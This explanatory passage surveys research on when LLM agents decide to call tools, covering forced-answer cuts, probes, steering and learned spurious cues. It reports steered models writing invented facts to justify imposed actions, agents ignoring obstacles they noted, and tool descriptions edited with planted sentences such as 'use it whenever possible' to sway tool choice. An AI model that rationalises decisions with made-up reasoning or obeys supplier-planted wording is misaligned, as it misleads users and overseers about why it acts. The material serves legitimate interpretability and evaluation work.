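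The split between the traces also shows that the decision wasn't complete before the reasoning began. All ten runs start from the same prompt, so apart from small rounding differences, the model's activations are identical until it samples its first reasoning token. Whatever separates the seven traces from the three must therefore come from the sampled text. It needn't be a good reason, and a chance difference such as starting with "Okay" instead of "Hmm" might be enough. If all ten traces had ended at 0.999, the developer could conclude much less, because a decision fixed in advance and reasoning that reliably reaches the same conclusion would both give that result.

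### Inflated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning tends to raise the probability of whatever follows it, whether or not it is correct. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this in models that answer questions about images. They ranked a model's answers by confidence and checked how well the ranking put correct answers above incorrect ones. Their main score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images.

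| Version of the model | Accuracy | Score, answer's probability | Score, agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

As accuracy rose, the probability of the answer became a worse guide to whether the answer was right. In the version trained to reason, that probability was no better than a random ranking. Agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one, became a better guide, though not everywhere. On a pet breed identification task, agreement's score fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when the model reasoned.

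Welch and colleagues attribute the inflation to the reasoning text, which commits the model to an answer before the answer begins. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length can't explain the inflation. To test their explanation, they took 3,900 questions where the model's answer appeared in its own reasoning, masked every mention of the answer, and recalculated the answer's probability. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On mathematical questions, random masking badly damaged the ranking, so the comparison there is less clear.

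The experiments did not include tool calls, but a call token that follows "I should search" is in the same position as an answer that follows "so the answer must be 3". A developer could mask the words that announce the search and read the call probability again. The 0.70 in the example above corresponds to agreement across traces. It measures how consistently the agent chooses to search, not whether it needs to.

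### Forcing the decision along a trace

To find out when a preference forms, a developer can interrupt the reasoning and make the model act immediately. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after each sentence of the reasoning trace. They cut the trace there, added the marker that closes the reasoning, wrote the opening of an answer, and let the model complete it. A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 forced answers, including one with no reasoning.

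To test the choice between calling and answering, the developer should close the reasoning and add nothing after it, because adding the opening of a call would make the choice for the model. The call probability at that point measures how likely the model is to call the tool, given the reasoning so far. The example trace below, for the Moon question, uses invented figures.

| Last sentence before the cut | Forced call probability | Log-odds |
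|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| "The user wants the year of the first Moon landing." | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| "I know this was 1969." | 0.22 | −1.3 |
| "But a source would be useful." | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| "I'll search for one." | 0.999 | 6.9 |

The preference settles at the earliest point after which searching stays more likely than not, which is the fourth of the table's five rows, counting the empty start as the first. The largest rise in log-odds comes one sentence later, but that sentence only announces the search. The developer repeats this for many traces and plots the distribution of settling points, ideally as a share of each trace's length, since traces differ in length.

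Datta and colleagues found two or more brief reversals in the forced answers per trace for most models on numerical problems, so they smoothed the sequence by accepting a new answer only after it had appeared at k cuts in a row. This rule misses any change that first appears in the last k − 1 cuts. A model that changes its answer only in its closing sentence would therefore appear not to have changed it at all, so the developer should plot the unsmoothed values as well.

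A forced decision can also differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. After "The user wants the year of the first Moon landing", the forced call probability in the table is 0.95, but most continuations might recall the date and answer directly. Resampling complete continuations from the same cut, as in the search for forking tokens, measures how often this happens. If the model mostly searches when forced to decide but mostly answers when allowed to continue, the rest of the reasoning usually changes the outcome. An early cut can also make the model behave as it would with reasoning switched off, and the forced decision then reflects that default rather than the text so far.

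### Evidence for early decisions

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue that models often choose before they reason. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, a different target from that of the necessity probes described earlier. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. The first benchmark, When2Call, contains requests where the right response may be a call, a direct answer, a question to the user, or an admission that the tools can't help. The second combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL): simple requests that a listed tool can handle, and requests that no listed tool fits.

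Just before the first reasoning token, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for all four pairs of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three. About 5% of the way into the trace, the AUROC fell, but it rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before reasoning and at the end matched more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It could also have a simpler cause. The last token before reasoning is always the same, while the token 5% into a trace varies from trace to trace, and this alone could make the activations harder for a linear probe to read.

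They then tried to change the choice by steering. They subtracted the average activations before a direct response from the average activations before a tool call, then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model ran. The table shows the share of 100 held-out choices that flipped in each direction at the highest steering strength they used.

| Model | Benchmark | Call became no call | No call became call |
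|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network. Steering changed the choice even in a case where the probe had given a probability of 0.9992 that Qwen3-4B would call a tool, in response to a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The steered model reasoned at length about whether it needed the state as well as the city, and then asked the user for more information.

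Many choices didn't flip under steering, and these tended to be the ones that had taken less reasoning beforehand. With reasoning on, the choices that flipped had longer traces before steering than those that didn't in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, although the difference was negligible in one. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the choices that flipped from no call to a call had averaged 420 reasoning tokens, against 158 for those that didn't flip. This would make sense if longer reasoning is a sign of a closer choice.

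However, steering can't show when the model made its choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it generated text, so it could have affected every reasoning sentence or the call token directly. Qwen3-4B changed its decision more often with reasoning on than off, which hints that some of the effect passed through the text. A better test would apply the vector only before the first reasoning token.

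Steering also changed how the models justified their decisions. Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered trace with the original and assigned the change to one of six categories. They agreed on 62% to 93% of pairs, compared with about 17% expected by chance. They agreed on the category for 161 flips from no call to a call, across both steered models and both benchmarks. In 108 of these, the steered reasoning contained invented facts, default values or intentions, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. For example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the steered Qwen3-4B's reasoning mentioned the mismatch, but the model still set the volume to 100.

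Among flips in the other direction, 61 of the 88 agreed cases involved extended hesitation or visible wavering, and only 4 involved invention. The tasks probably explain part of this difference. If no tool fits a request, a model can argue for calling one only by making something up or ignoring an obstacle, but it can nearly always find a reason to ask for more detail. The experiment shows that these models can write a justification for an action imposed by an outside influence. It is harder to say whether they do the same on ordinary runs, because the influence here came from the steering vector.

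Forced decisions also suggest that models choose early, at least about which tool to use. Datta and colleagues gave models a list of tools and required them to select exactly one. Across six combinations of model and reasoning setting, the forced selection never changed in 87% to 99% of traces. On mathematical problems with numerical answers, the forced answer stayed the same in only 8% to 31% of traces, so the method can evidently detect changes. Stopping Qwen3-4B before any reasoning lowered its accuracy on the numerical problems by about 60 percentage points, so its reasoning there contributed something that the model lacked at the start.

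The tool-selection result is weak evidence about the decision whether to call a tool, because every response had to be a call. Easy requests would also produce this result. If a request is about the weather and a tool is named get_weather, even careful reasoning should not change which tool the model selects.

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses early predictions to speed up agents by starting a likely tool call while the model is still reasoning. At or near the start of the reasoning, the system copies the run, writes the opening of a call into the copy, and has the model fill in the tool's name and arguments. If the original run later makes exactly the same call, the result is already available.

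With Qwen3-32B, the copy named the right tool in 74.6% of cases on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and in 83.7% to 99.6% on four other benchmarks. The highest figure was for HotpotQA, where the agent searches Wikipedia and has few other options. The arguments were much harder to predict. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, the copy named the right tool in 98.3% of cases but got the exact arguments in 7.6%. It got the exact arguments in 61.0% of cases with 80% of the reasoning available, and in 97.5% at the end of the reasoning.

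So the reasoning helped determine what the model searched for, even where the tool was predictable from the start. But the 7.6% figure overstates how much was still undecided, because "first Moon landing year" and "year of first Moon landing" would count as different arguments. Datta and colleagues used a looser test, which treated two search queries as the same if a text-comparison model rated them very similar. By that test, the query never changed in 54% to 88% of traces.

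Forcing a call doesn't show whether the model would have chosen to call or answer. Bai and colleagues found 11 turns on tau2-bench where Qwen3-32B made no call on its own but the forced copies did. They judged that the model should have made nine of these calls, so forcing may help correct an overcautious agent.

### Predictability and commitment

The step from "predictable before reasoning" to "decided before reasoning" is the weakest part of the case for early decisions. An agent could do all its deliberation in writing and search only if it concludes that the answer could have changed since its training. Requests that contain "today" or "latest" would nearly always lead to a search, and requests about the Moon landing would not. A probe that detects those words at the end of the prompt would predict the action almost perfectly, even though the agent makes the decision later, in its written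 reasoning.

If a probe has a high AUROC before the first reasoning token, the prompt largely determines the outcome. The activations at that position depend only on the prompt, so if a model calls the tool in 70% of its traces for one prompt, no probe there can predict individual runs of that prompt with more than 70% accuracy. If a probe does very well across many prompts, most of them must have call rates near 0 or 1. The model could arrive at those rates by choosing early or by reasoning its way to the same choice in nearly every run.

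A **text-only baseline** is the minimum control. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict the same choices from the words of the prompt, without the model's activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The main results from Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include this comparison. It is important for their benchmarks because some When2Call prompts contain no tools, so a classifier could identify those cases from the empty list alone.

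A probe that beats the baseline may not have found a decision. A network can detect that a request matches a tool's description, which word counts would miss, and this match may be an input to the decision rather than the decision itself. A tougher baseline is another language model that reads the same prompt. Bai and colleagues ran this comparison for a different purpose, using the smaller Qwen3-4B to predict the calls of Qwen3-32B. On tau2-bench, the small model predicted the exact call, including its arguments, in 59% of cases, while the large model predicted its own calls in 79%. The small model can't contain the large model's decision, so most of what made these calls predictable could be inferred from the prompt. The remaining 20 points might reflect something particular to the large model, or just its greater ability.

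Saying that a model has committed to a choice is a stronger claim than saying that its choice is predictable, because commitment implies that the model would make the same choice even if its reasoning pointed the other way. A developer can test this only by altering the reasoning and seeing what the model then does.

### Evidence for later decisions

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used a text-only baseline and reached a different conclusion about timing. Its assistant follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The assistant makes no tool calls, but this decision is similar to choosing between a tool call and an answer. Mendi and Bent trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations at five stages.

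| Stage of the reasoning | AUROC for speaking or staying silent |
|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.631 |
| Before reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End | 0.976 |

For at least three quarters of the trace, the probe predicted the choice barely better than a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. In a version of the model fine-tuned to choose without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, against a baseline of 0.621. The probes could therefore detect an early choice when the model had made one.

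Mendi and Bent's disagreement with Esakkiraja and colleagues may come partly from how the two teams assembled their examples. Mendi and Bent noticed that their cases for speaking came from constructed scenarios, while many cases for silence came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could score well by telling the two sources apart, so the team compared only cases within the same family of scenarios. BFCL's mix of solvable and unsolvable requests poses a similar problem. The tasks also differ in how obvious the right action is, since a missing tool is easier to spot than a good moment to interrupt.

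Their result rests on only 196 examples, and a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. On full conversations rather than short reconstructed ones, the probe did modestly better than the baseline before reasoning began. The final value of 0.976 may also come partly from the text, because by then the model has often written down its conclusion and the probe may be detecting that. This makes 0.976 a poor measure of any hidden decision, although the written conclusion would still come late.

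When it should have stayed silent, Qwen3-8B spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. Mendi and Bent tested how much the content of the reasoning mattered by cutting traces short. When they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more choices changed than when they only cut it, so disturbing the reasoning format was enough to push the model back towards always speaking. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the choices back towards those the model made with the full trace, an effect of content that Mendi and Bent describe as modest but statistically reliable. Without the filler control, a researcher who deleted reasoning would have attributed the whole change to content.

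They also found that the chosen token's probability was close to 1 with reasoning, without it, and with corrupted reasoning. Methods that score each sentence of the reasoning by how much it raises the final action's probability therefore gave every sentence about zero. Log-odds would keep small differences visible, but they wouldn't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of its format.

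In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their agent's choices formed around the middle of the reasoning trace. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. At each step it reasons and then moves in one of four directions. The researchers forced a move at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92.

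The forced preference settled at a median of 49% of the way through the trace, after an average of six changes. In the 753 decisions with an identifiable sentence where the agent explicitly committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. The probability curve was nearly the same using only the text before the agent first proposed any move, so the rise wasn't just the agent repeating itself. About half the trace came after the preference had settled, which supports the idea that models explain choices they have already made, although the choice had not been made when the trace began.

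### The gap between belief and action

A model might also have the right information and fail to use it. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure this by estimating what the agent believed about its position, the key and the door, and how much it valued each possible state. The beliefs came from probes. For the values, they fitted a model to the agent's own moves, on the assumption that it tends to move towards states it values more. The belief-action gap is then

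R = max_b E[g(b)] − E[g(a)]

where a is the move the agent made, b ranges over all four moves, g is the value of the state that a move leads to, and E is the average over the states that the agent might believe it is in. R is zero if the agent made the best move given its estimated beliefs and values.

The average gap, R, fell from 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning, so sharper beliefs don't seem to explain the improvement. But the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Since Okcu and colleagues fitted the two stages separately, some of the fall in R may come from a better fit rather than better decisions.

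A simpler comparison doesn't use the fitted values. The researchers asked the agent questions about its surroundings at points throughout its reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with a change in whether any of its answers to six basic questions was correct. In three failures they examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. The changes in preferred move therefore usually didn't come from correcting these basic facts.

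Changing the written reasoning had a large effect on the agent's preferred move. The researchers paired the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The agent then gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that grid. In another test, the researchers added a sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. This reversed the preference every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. A settled preference can therefore still change, so calling it a commitment may be too strong.

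Editing activations had much less effect. A steering vector applied to the last 12 or so reasoning tokens changed the decision as intended in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations in that window with those from another decision did so in at most 20.8%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the steering results of Esakkiraja and colleagues, who applied their vector throughout the reasoning. When only a short window was altered, the agent could still attend to the rest of its trace.

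### What would count as reasoning that did the work

The added sentence in the grid experiment identified the correct move without giving a reason. A model that just follows the latest instruction in its own text would respond just as strongly. To show that a reason affected the decision, the developer needs to change the reason without mentioning the action.

In the trace for the Moon question, the call probability rose from 0.22 to 0.81 after the sentence "But a source would be useful." The developer can replace that sentence, close the reasoning, and read the call probability again. The following invented figures show what two agents might do.

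| Replacement sentence | Agent that weighs reasons | Agent with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "But a source would be useful." (original) | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| "The user doesn't need a source." | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| "The question is about spaceflight." | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The first agent's choice depends on the sentence's claim about sources. The neutral sentence leaves the probability close to its earlier 0.22, so merely adding a sentence isn't enough to change the choice. The rule-following agent searches regardless of what the reasoning contains. The developer should then let both agents continue from each version and count their calls, because a model that receives an odd sentence may correct it a few lines later. Repeating the test on dozens of questions would show whether the pattern holds beyond one trace.

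An agent could pass this test and still choose its reasons to suit an early preference. If it leans towards searching, it may write that a source would be useful just to justify a search. Changing the facts in the prompt can reveal this. Suppose the user says, "I only need the year, no source." If the written reasoning determines the decision, the agent should stop writing that a source would be useful and therefore search less often. If it replaces that reason with another and searches just as often, the preference for searching probably came before the reasons.

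## Testing whether the decision follows a learned cue

Changing the facts in the prompt also works on an agent that writes no reasoning before it acts. The developer changes one thing at a time and reads the probability of a tool call after each change. Some changes affect whether the model needs the tool. Others add or remove a cue, which is a feature of the prompt that changes the action without affecting whether the tool is needed. An agent that searches because of a cue will search whenever the cue appears, even for a date it already knows.

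### Varying the cue and the need

A model that knows the answer to "In what year did an Apollo mission last land on the Moon?" doesn't need to search, because the answer, 1972, is fixed. If "a Chinese mission" replaces "an Apollo mission", the model does need to search, because the answer may have changed since its training. To add a cue, the developer can put the line "Research query" above each question, which doesn't change what the model knows. Using each question with and without this line gives four prompts. The call probabilities below are invented, with log-odds in brackets.

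| | Without the cue | With the cue | Rise in log-odds from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool not needed | 0.02 (−3.9) | 0.97 (3.5) | 7.4 |
| Tool needed | 0.90 (2.2) | 0.999 (6.9) | 4.7 |
| Rise in log-odds from need | 6.1 | 3.4 | |

With the cue present, need raises the probability of a tool call by only 0.029, from 0.97 to 0.999. The log-odds rise by 3.4, so the odds of a call are about 31 times higher when the model needs the tool. The agent is therefore still sensitive to need, but the probabilities are too close to 1 to show this clearly. Without the cue, need adds 6.1 to the log-odds, so the cue reduces the effect of need by a little under half. Measured in probability, the effect falls from 0.88 to 0.029, a loss of 97%, and a developer who looked only at probabilities would probably conclude that the agent ignores need when the cue is present.

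Greedy decoding would produce a search in both cued cases, so the remaining sensitivity doesn't affect the agent's behaviour for now, but it does affect what a remedy could achieve. If a new instruction lowered the log-odds by 5 on every prompt, the cued probabilities would fall to 0.18 when the model doesn't need the tool and 0.87 when it does, and greedy decoding would then choose correctly in both cases. A real instruction may not lower the log-odds equally on every prompt. Sun and colleagues tried cost warnings, which removed useful calls along with needless ones.

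One set of four prompts is too few, because the "Apollo" and "Chinese" prompts differ in more than whether they need the tool. The developer should write several dozen such sets on different subjects, run each question without the tool to confirm whether it is labeled correctly as needing it, and average the differences in log-odds. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 across 50 sets, their average has a standard error of about 0.28. Testing a neutral line such as "Query 14" shows how much of the cue's effect comes from adding any line at all. If 0.97 and 0.999 are rounded, the log-odds difference of 3.4 could be anything from 2.8 to 4.3.

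### A cue that training tied to a tool

Yang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a cue of this kind in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could call a search engine and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath, where Python can help. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, one cue appeared on every question of one type and on none of the other.

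Yang and colleagues attached three cues that suggested searching to the factual questions: a line that imitated a web index entry, the tag [REFERENCE], and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. They attached the other three cues, which suggested programming, to the mathematics problems: the header of a Python notebook cell, a shebang line (the first line of a script, which names the program that runs it), and the tag [CODE].

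After 30 training steps, they gave the model each test question twice, with and without the cue, and measured

Δ = tool-call rate with the cue − tool-call rate without it

on questions where the tool was no help. For the search cues these were DeepMath problems and problems from GSM8K, which played no part in training. The table shows how often the model searched.

| Cue | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
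|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| [REFERENCE] | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The largest Δ was 39.2 percentage points, for the web index line on GSM8K. The same cues raised the search rate by at most 0.4 points before training and at most 1.8 points after training without cues, so the link between cue and search came from the cued training. The model often followed the cue on the test problems, even though that training had never put a search cue on a mathematics problem.

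This was hard to detect from the final answers. Despite the extra searches, adding the web index line only lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The programming cues had no comparable effect. On Natural Questions and 2Wiki, another set of factual questions, they changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3 to +5.2 points. The shebang line produced the 5.2-point rise, but it also raised the rate by 4.1 points in a model trained without it.

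Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%, so the model learned to use search well but made no progress with Python. They then swapped the cues. Programming cues on factual questions raised searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on mathematics problems raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 2.2 points. A strong link formed only when the model was learning the task and the cue's meaning matched the tool.

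The first condition may be better described as improvement than as competence. The model solved about 90% of the GSM8K problems before this training began, so it was already good at school mathematics, but it did not improve on DeepMath. Reinforcement learning strengthens a tool call where calling earns more reward than the alternatives, and a cue can pick up some of that strength only if calling brings such a gain. The experiment can't separate competence from improvement as explanations, because the model improved on only one task and only one tool went with that task.

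The link also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with the same task in training. For the answer-tag instruction on DeepMath, Δ was 21.7 points when 100% of the cued training examples were factual questions, 12.1 at 90% and 11.7 at 80%. It was zero at 70% and below 2.5 at 60% and 50%. Each level had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The remedy was a second reward that penalized unnecessary tool calls. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and the tool call and judged whether a competent model would need the tool to answer correctly. Each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 points, while a correct answer added 1. This reduced Δ to 0.3 points or less for all three search cues, with little change in accuracy. But those results come from mathematics problems, where no search is needed. A model that had learned never to search on mathematics would produce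 the same results, so they don't show that the model had learned to judge when a search is needed.

These experiments show that a short period of training can tie a tool to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary training does this, because they used one small model, a single run per condition and, in most runs, a perfect correlation between the two. They also report call rates rather than probabilities. A rate of 40% could mean a call probability of 0.4 on every problem, or a probability near 1 on two fifths of the problems and near 0 on the rest. A developer would have to record the probabilities to tell which.

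### Edits to a tool's description

The prompt scaffold can contain cues too. A model can judge a tool only by its name, description and argument list, all of which the tool's supplier writes. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from BFCL that each required one tool, listed that tool twice, and edited the description of one copy. They counted how often a model called each copy with correct arguments. Because list order also affected the choice, they ran every comparison in both orders. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of requests and the second in 13.6%.

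The single edit that worked best added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose, with an instruction to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Across ten models, the averages were 81.8% and 7.3%, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, never correctly used the original. Describing the tool as actively maintained also worked on GPT-4.1 (79.7% against 18.6%) but less well on Qwen2.5-7B (47.7% against 27.1%). Combining several edits led both models to use the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original.

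If two tools look the same and one is described as better, it is reasonable for an agent that can't check the description to prefer that tool, and "use it whenever possible" is an instruction. Responding to such wording therefore doesn't show that these models choose tools by a crude rule. The order effect is better evidence of a learned cue, because a tool's position in the list carries no information about its quality.

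Every request in the experiment also needed a tool, so the results show which tool the model calls, not whether it calls one. The developer can test the choice between calling and answering by making the same edit to the description of web_search and reading the call probability for the Moon question. The effect on probability may be much smaller there. A ratio of 7.5 to 1 between two otherwise equal options corresponds to about 2 units of log-odds. If the description already contained such a sentence and removing it lowered the log-odds by 2 units, the call probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.985.

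### Making the search worthless

Psychologists have a standard test, called outcome devaluation, for whether an action depends on its result. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food (a goal-directed action) or because the lever has come to trigger the press (a habit). To tell which, the experimenter makes the food unattractive after training and checks whether the rat still presses.

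*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports the original experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food whether or not they pressed. One group was then conditioned to dislike the earned food, and a control group was conditioned to dislike the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls. The lever delivered no food during this test. Otherwise, the rats could have learned to stop pressing because they received a food they disliked, and the experiment would have measured that new learning.

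Rats can lose this sensitivity after extensive training, which suggests that practice turns actions into habits. The effect is hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, volunteers practiced pressing a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock, for either 6 or 99 trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the volunteers so, and counted how often they still pressed for that side. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many animal studies also found that actions remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. So even if a language model has seen thousands of examples of searching, its searches may not be habits.

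Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the test for AI agents. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then makes the outcome worthless, with or without telling them, and tests both copies without feedback. The paper presents the design and its predictions, but the experiment has not been completed.

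A developer with a finished agent can devalue the search by changing the prompt. The next table shows invented results for two agents that both start at 0.998 on the Moon question.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Agent sensitive to the outcome | Agent with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 (6.2) | 0.998 (6.2) |
| "The calculator is offline." | 0.998 (6.2) | 0.998 (6.2) |
| "Each search costs the user five dollars." | 0.88 (2.0) | 0.998 (6.2) |
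| "The web_search tool is offline." | 0.27 (−1.0) | 0.997 (5.8) |
| "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969." | 0.05 (−2.9) | 0.998 (6.2) |

The sentence about the calculator is a control, like the rats' aversion to the free food, because it describes a fault that doesn't affect searching. The developer stops after reading the call token, so no search runs and the agent can't learn from an error message that the tool is broken.

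If the log-odds don't fall, the developer should ask the model in a separate run whether a search would work. De Wit and colleagues made a similar check by asking volunteers afterwards how sure they had been that the shock would not come. If the model answers "no" but still gives a search a probability of 0.997, it has the information but doesn't use it in the choice. A "yes" means that it has misread the prompt, so its searching is no evidence of a habit. When people fail the test, the result is similarly ambiguous, because either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control could explain their behaviour.

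The three devaluations aren't equally informative. An agent might sensibly try a tool that the prompt describes as offline, in case it is working again, and some users may consider five dollars a fair price. Putting the answer in the context leaves the fewest good reasons to call the tool, although a cautious agent might still call it to verify the answer.

### Tools that stop working without warning

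In the previous test, the agent is told that a tool is useless. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests whether agents can learn this from failed calls. The idea comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice.

Ye's agents used three groups of tools to arrange meetings over 90 turns. The groups did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and a call to either of the others returned a bare failure message. The working group changed after turns 15, 40 and 65, except in control runs, where it stayed the same. The table compares the control runs after turn 40 with runs where the working group changed to one that had never worked before.

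| Model | Turns with no call to the working group, no change | Turns with no call to the working group, after a change | Turns that completed the task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 0% | 39% | 60% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 6% | 34% | 66% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 19% | 57% | 39% |
| gpt-5.5 | 2% | 13% | 87% |

All four models did worse after the change. GPT-5.5 did best, partly because it called all three groups in 51% of turns after the change. It repeated the same combination of groups throughout a period in 9% of cases, compared with 50% to 66% for the other models.

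Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but mimo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently respond to failures when told how. Their good scores came from following a simple rule, so adapting to failure doesn't prove that a model deliberated.

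A poor score doesn't prove habit either. Ye points out that an agent can miss the working group because it never settled on any group or is still exploring. When a routine did form, it formed during the session, with the agent's earlier calls in the context, whereas Yang and colleagues' cues worked through training. The developer can test the Moon agent in a similar way by making web_search fail on five earlier questions and then reading the call probability for the Moon question. If the probability is still 0.998 and the log-odds are no lower than without the failures, the agent isn't using its recent experience.

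### Good rules and narrow rules

An agent passes all these tests if cues barely affect its log-odds while need and devaluation change them a lot. Such an agent may deliberate, or it may follow rules that take account of need and devaluation, such as "Don't search if the answer is in the context" and "Don't call a tool that the prompt describes as offline." Training examples could teach both rules.

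Researchers who study planning in animals have run into this difficulty. In a common experiment, the animal chooses between two actions, each of which usually leads to a different place that may hold a reward. A planner works out which action leads to the place that currently offers rewards. But the rule "If the left-hand place gave a reward recently, take the first action" produces much the same choices without any planning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that strategies without planning can look like planning under certain conditions. The experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* therefore occasionally reversed which action usually led to which place. A planner can adjust to a reversal, but a fixed rule linking reward location to action fails.

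The equivalent test for a tool-using agent is a question where a relation that a rule would rely on doesn't hold. Questions with the word "last" often concern something recent, so searching whenever the word appears is usually right. The Apollo question contains "last", but its answer can't change. If an agent searches on that question as readily as on the one about the Chinese mission, that is evidence of a narrow rule, provided that the model reliably answers "1972" without the tool.

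### The Moon question

The next table gives invented log-odds for three agents that all start at 0.998 on the original question.

| Question | Search needed? | Agent that searches for any fact | Agent that responds to "last" | Agent that responds to need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In what year did humans first land on the Moon?" | No | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| "In what year did an Apollo mission last land on the Moon?" | No | 6.2 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
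| "In what year did a Chinese mission last land on the Moon?" | Yes | 6.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Every probability in the table lies between 0.998 and 0.9999, so all three agents would search almost every time. A count of their calls would show no difference between them, but the log-odds do. The first agent's log-odds of searching are similar for all three questions. The second agent's rise by 3 when the question contains the cue word, and the third's rise by 3 only when the answer could have changed. The third agent still searches when asked about the first Moon landing because something else in the prompt or its training keeps the log-odds high. The developer can look for the cause by removing parts of the scaffold one at a time, starting with any sentence that recommends the search tool.

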